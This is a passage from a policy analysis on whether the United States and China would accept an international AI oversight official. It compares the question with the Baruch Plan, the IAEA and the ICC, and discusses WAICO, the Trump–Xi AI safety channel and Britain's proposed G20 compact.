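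Multi-year funding would make threats like the one in 2002 much less effective. Members could fix the dues for the official's whole term and pay each year's share before the year began. The US Congress normally approves money annually and could refuse to commit to later years, which is a reason to keep the reserve as well. A fixed charge on frontier developers would bring in steadier money, but the office would then depend on the industry's prosperity. The charge would also have to go through the members' treasuries so that no company could withhold it.

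A sunset clause would end the post, or its strongest powers, on a set date unless members renewed them. It is the simplest protection against an office outliving its purpose, as the High Representative's may have done in Bosnia. But it brings back the problem that a single term was meant to solve, because the official would seek votes to renew the institution instead of votes for their own reappointment. A developer under investigation could also try to hold out until the date. Ten years would be long enough to discourage developers from waiting. The renewal vote should fall in the middle of an official's term, when neither the outgoing head nor a new candidate has a job at stake. The register of chips and the incident records should be kept even if members let the power to halt training runs expire.

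## Whether the United States and China would accept the post

Rules that protect an honest official will achieve little if the United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models, never accept the post. Neither country signed the Finnish-Norwegian call at its launch, and in October Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) still described every signatory as arguably a middle power. Atomic energy raised the same problem in 1946, when the United States, which led in the technology, wrote the plan for an international authority and the Soviet Union refused it.

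### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission on atomic energy. In March a group of American advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer concluded that inspection alone could not stop a state from turning a power programme into a weapons programme. They wanted an international body to own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants, leaving harmless work to individual countries. If a government seized a plant, everyone else would know at once.

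President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. On 14 June he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would manage dangerous plants, license and inspect other atomic work, and see that violators were punished. No permanent member of the Security Council would be able to veto a punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once the system was working.

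Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months. The veto would stay. Under Baruch's timetable, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own research while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make more. Moscow also expected the United States and its allies to outvote it in the new authority. In August 1945, Joseph Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and inspectors would have found it. The commission approved the American plan on 31 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it stalled in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

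Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind the original plan, thought Baruch's clauses on punishment added nothing and were almost certain to put the Russians off. Nobody could punish a great power for building bombs without going to war. The same is true of a great power that breaks rules on AI. An official whom neither Washington nor Beijing could block would look powerful in a treaty but could not force either to obey.

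The order of concessions matters too. The United States is ahead in AI, so a cap on training would tend to preserve its lead. If China had to register its chips before American developers accepted any limit, it could object as Gromyko did. The MIRI draft treaty reduces this problem by binding both countries from the start and letting either block decisions in the council, but it would still leave the United States ahead.

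### How a weaker agency became acceptable

In 1953 Eisenhower proposed an agency that would hold nuclear material donated by the great powers and lend it out for peaceful use. The Soviet Union at first refused to discuss the idea until states renounced the bomb. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, also correctly warned the Americans that power reactors around the world would produce material for weapons. The United States began drafting a statute with its allies anyway, and the Soviet Union eventually joined the talks rather than leave the agency to them. A conference approved the statute unanimously in October 1956.

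The agency was acceptable largely because of what its founders had left out:

| | Baruch's authority, 1946 | IAEA, 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The authority would manage them | States and companies keep them |
| Existing bombs | The United States gives them up once controls work | Outside the agency's remit |
| Who faces inspection | Every state | States that receive the agency's help or ask for inspection |
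| Punishment | No veto | The agency can withdraw its help and report to the Security Council, where the veto applies |

Both powers gained from this. The United States could export reactors under some international checks and look generous while its arsenal grew. The Soviet Union got a secure seat on the board, a way to win friends in developing countries, and inspectors who had no authority over its weapons. It was lukewarm about inspection until the 1960s, when it saw that inspectors could help stop West Germany from getting the bomb.

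The United States and the Soviet Union also quarrelled over who should run the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its first director general, Sterling Cole, had been an American congressman. In 1961 the Soviet Union opposed his successor, Sigvard Eklund of Sweden, but Eklund stayed for twenty years and won Soviet support. A global AI official might also have to earn acceptance while in office.

The bargain is hard to copy because the superpowers had accepted an official who inspected other countries but not their own. This made sense when the aim was to stop the bomb from spreading. An AI official with the same exemptions could enter a data centre in Norway but not one in California or Shanghai, and so would miss most frontier AI development.

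Since 1997 the OPCW has been able to inspect chemical plants in both the United States and China. But the 1998 American law that put the chemical weapons treaty into effect lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad. Congress would probably attach similar conditions to an AI treaty, and China would want the same rights. If a government refused an inspection, the official could report the refusal but would not learn what was in the building.

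### China's organisation in Shanghai

China has founded its own AI organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter and to making AI beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua's summary mentions no power to inspect companies or test models, so WAICO's head would be a coordinator.

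*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reported that China had proposed the organisation a year earlier and that no country had formally announced before the signing that it would join. Besides China, the founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries. This list omits at most one founder, so the United States and nearly all its Western allies stayed out.

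Xi Jinping presented WAICO the next day as an answer to the call of the global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He has also warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", and proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of large emerging economies (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). This is a good offer to governments that want to build AI rather than just rent it. Guterres, who attended, called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had launched in 2023. He also said every nation needs a seat at the table, though most do not have one in WAICO.

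Xinhua did not name a head or a start date in either of its reports. States usually have to ratify such an agreement after signing it, and even the IAEA's statute took nine months to come into force, so the missing details are not a sign of failure. Whoever gets the job will run the first intergovernmental organisation devoted to AI. But Washington is unlikely to trust an official whose host government also regulates many of the developers in question. China could raise the same objection to the US-led forum that OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed in July.

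### Washington's refusal and its channel to Beijing

The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already rejected central control at the UN, and Trump repeated the position on 19 November at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, chaired by Xi. He said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and would not let anything control or stifle AI. He also said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, as The Daily Jagran reported. His government spends little on managing them. The American institute that tests AI models gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

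Yet this administration has agreed to talk to China about AI safety. When Xi visited Washington in September, he and Trump agreed to set up a safety channel, and the White House said they would both call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). The arrangement consists of a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Some analysts thought it might matter more than the trade deals, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). Axios reported at the time that the next exchange was due by November.

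By early December the known results were modest. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The agreement goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. It also covers a subject that governments kept out of the UN's scientific panel and Dialogue. But Bessent described no way to check it. In the Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. AsiaOne's report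 mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor any use of the incident channel.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. These restrictions would make it very hard for China to accept an inspecting official's register of chips, because Washington would learn from it how many chips China had, where they were, and which had got past American export controls. Beijing would probably want the restrictions eased in exchange, but Trump's officials have just promised to enforce them.

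A private channel between the United States and China suits both governments because no third party learns anything from it, but that secrecy also makes it a poor substitute for an international official. If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American bank, Beijing could tell Washington privately, and a hospital in Kenya with the same security weakness might never hear about it.

### Starting with the two

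In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union moved from private contacts to rules that other countries also joined. They set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The following month they and Britain took less than two weeks to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and more than 100 countries signed it within months. In 1967 the two superpowers presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other governments won changes to the text, and the treaty gave the IAEA's director general most of the inspection work that the agency does today.

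An AI version might begin with warnings about escaped agents and stolen models. The two governments could then agree on a capability threshold, which would require a common test. Once they had that test, they would have a reason to ask a third party to apply it to everyone else. The official would come in at that stage, first as a secretary keeping records and later with powers over other countries' developers.

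This route has the best chance of reaching the laboratories that matter most, but it depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem while they were both in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, which offers little assurance about their successors. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told the newspaper that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that easy results could build trust. It may be a long time before the two governments trust each other enough to share test results.

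Other countries might also refuse rules written by the United States and China. India has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory. The United States and China would find it easier to agree to stop developers in other countries than to slow their own, but an official appointed for that purpose would not police the two countries leading in AI.

### Starting without them

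A coalition of countries has created a powerful international post despite American and Chinese opposition. In 1998 both countries voted against the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, whose prosecutor can open investigations with the judges' approval. The court began work in 2002. In 2020 the judges allowed an investigation in Afghanistan that covered American personnel, and the United States sanctioned the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda. Her successor, Karim Khan, set the American part aside in 2021, citing limited resources. The United States sanctioned him too in 2025, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Khan reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email account, though Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. An AI official who investigated American companies would need computers and software from outside the United States.

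Britain is now the main country trying to organise a coalition. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the Group of 20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI during the British presidency. He proposes that humans keep control of AI systems, developers disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts assess how companies manage those risks, and the public benefits (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). He cited a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which found "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

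The plan is still vague. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting, quotes a senior figure who wants something close to a "coalition of the willing". Some officials envisage two stages. Companies would first follow technical standards and largely supervise themselves. A formal agreement on regulation would come later, probably against resistance from the United States, China or both. A Labour member of Parliament complained that neither Beijing nor Washington had any idea what Britain wanted.

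In the Chatham House article *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs the support of the United States and China. It does need both within the G20, because both are members and the group works by consensus. A compact that both could sign might be little more than Burnham's principles. A stricter text would have to come from a smaller group, which could announce it in Manchester without the others' agreement.

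The calendar gives governments several chances:

| Date | Meeting | What it could do for the post |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2026 | G20, Miami | Trump and Xi expect to meet again; no separate session on AI is likely |
| March 2027 | G20 negotiators | Settle the outline of what Manchester might agree |
| May 2027 | Global Dialogue, New York | Discuss Guterres's framework with every UN member invited |
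| June 2027 | AI summit, Switzerland | Seek commitments from companies as well as governments |
| From September 2027 | UN General Assembly session | Decide whether the UN's AI panel and Dialogue continue |
| 27–28 November 2027 | G20, Manchester | Sign Burnham's compact, or a stricter text among fewer states |

Burnham told members of Parliament that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards, according to the Greek account. A coalition that shared that view would recruit members in New York in May and appoint an interim coordinator by the summer.

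Such a coalition could influence developers considerably by setting conditions on market access. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and South Korea had a combined economy of about $33 trillion in 2024, against about $29 trillion for the United States, so few developers would want to lose all of them. The members could share one official to certify developers, and could refuse approval to any company that would not let that official's staff see how it used its models internally. This would let the official see some of what happened inside a Californian laboratory without an American law, as long as the company preferred inspection to losing the sales.

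The conditions would work poorly against a developer that gives its models away, as several Chinese companies do, because anyone can download a copy. They would not work at all against a laboratory that sold its best model only to its own government. Washington could also forbid companies to admit the inspectors. The coalition has one stronger form of pressure, which is to cut off supplies needed to make AI chips. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. Losing these supplies would hurt American and Chinese developers far more than losing a market. But cutting them off would be an act of economic warfare against the United States, the coalition's most important ally and largest supplier of AI, and the Dutch and South Korean governments seem very unlikely to agree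 to it in peacetime.

### After a disaster

Rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore, according to Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026). Britain's foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, wrote in July that nuclear agreement came only after Hiroshima and that AI should not need an equivalent (The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK’s Cooper warns* (2026)). The history is less encouraging than her comparison implies, because Hiroshima led to a bold proposal within ten months but to a working agency only after twelve years. By then the American arsenal had grown from about nine bombs to more than 5,000.

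Governments agreed much faster after later disasters, but mostly on modest powers. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing in public for more than two days, until workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months after the accident, both superpowers signed a convention that obliges states to notify others of nuclear accidents that could affect them. The IAEA already existed and could draft it. After the financial crisis of 2008 began, the G20 created the Financial Stability Board less than seven months after Lehman Brothers collapsed. It did so in London under Gordon Brown, whose example Burnham hopes to follow. Both the United States and China joined, but the board's chair is a coordinator with no legal power over any government.

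These cases suggest that Washington and Beijing might accept a duty to report incidents, and an official to receive the reports, within months of a bad enough accident. Persuading them to accept an official with the power to inspect would be much harder. The Security Council can act faster still. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism, but it did not define terrorism, and some governments later used the resolution to justify laws against their domestic opponents.

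An AI disaster could also divide the two powers, because its source might be harder to identify than that of the Chernobyl accident. Burnham said that AI tools had helped whoever attacked Britain's work and pensions ministry in November, but investigators had not established who was responsible. If a similar attack shut down an American power grid, each government might suspect the other for weeks, and the incident channel would face its first serious test. Governments that expect a crisis to change minds would do well to agree on a draft mandate beforehand and give it to a coordinator who can already reach both governments directly.
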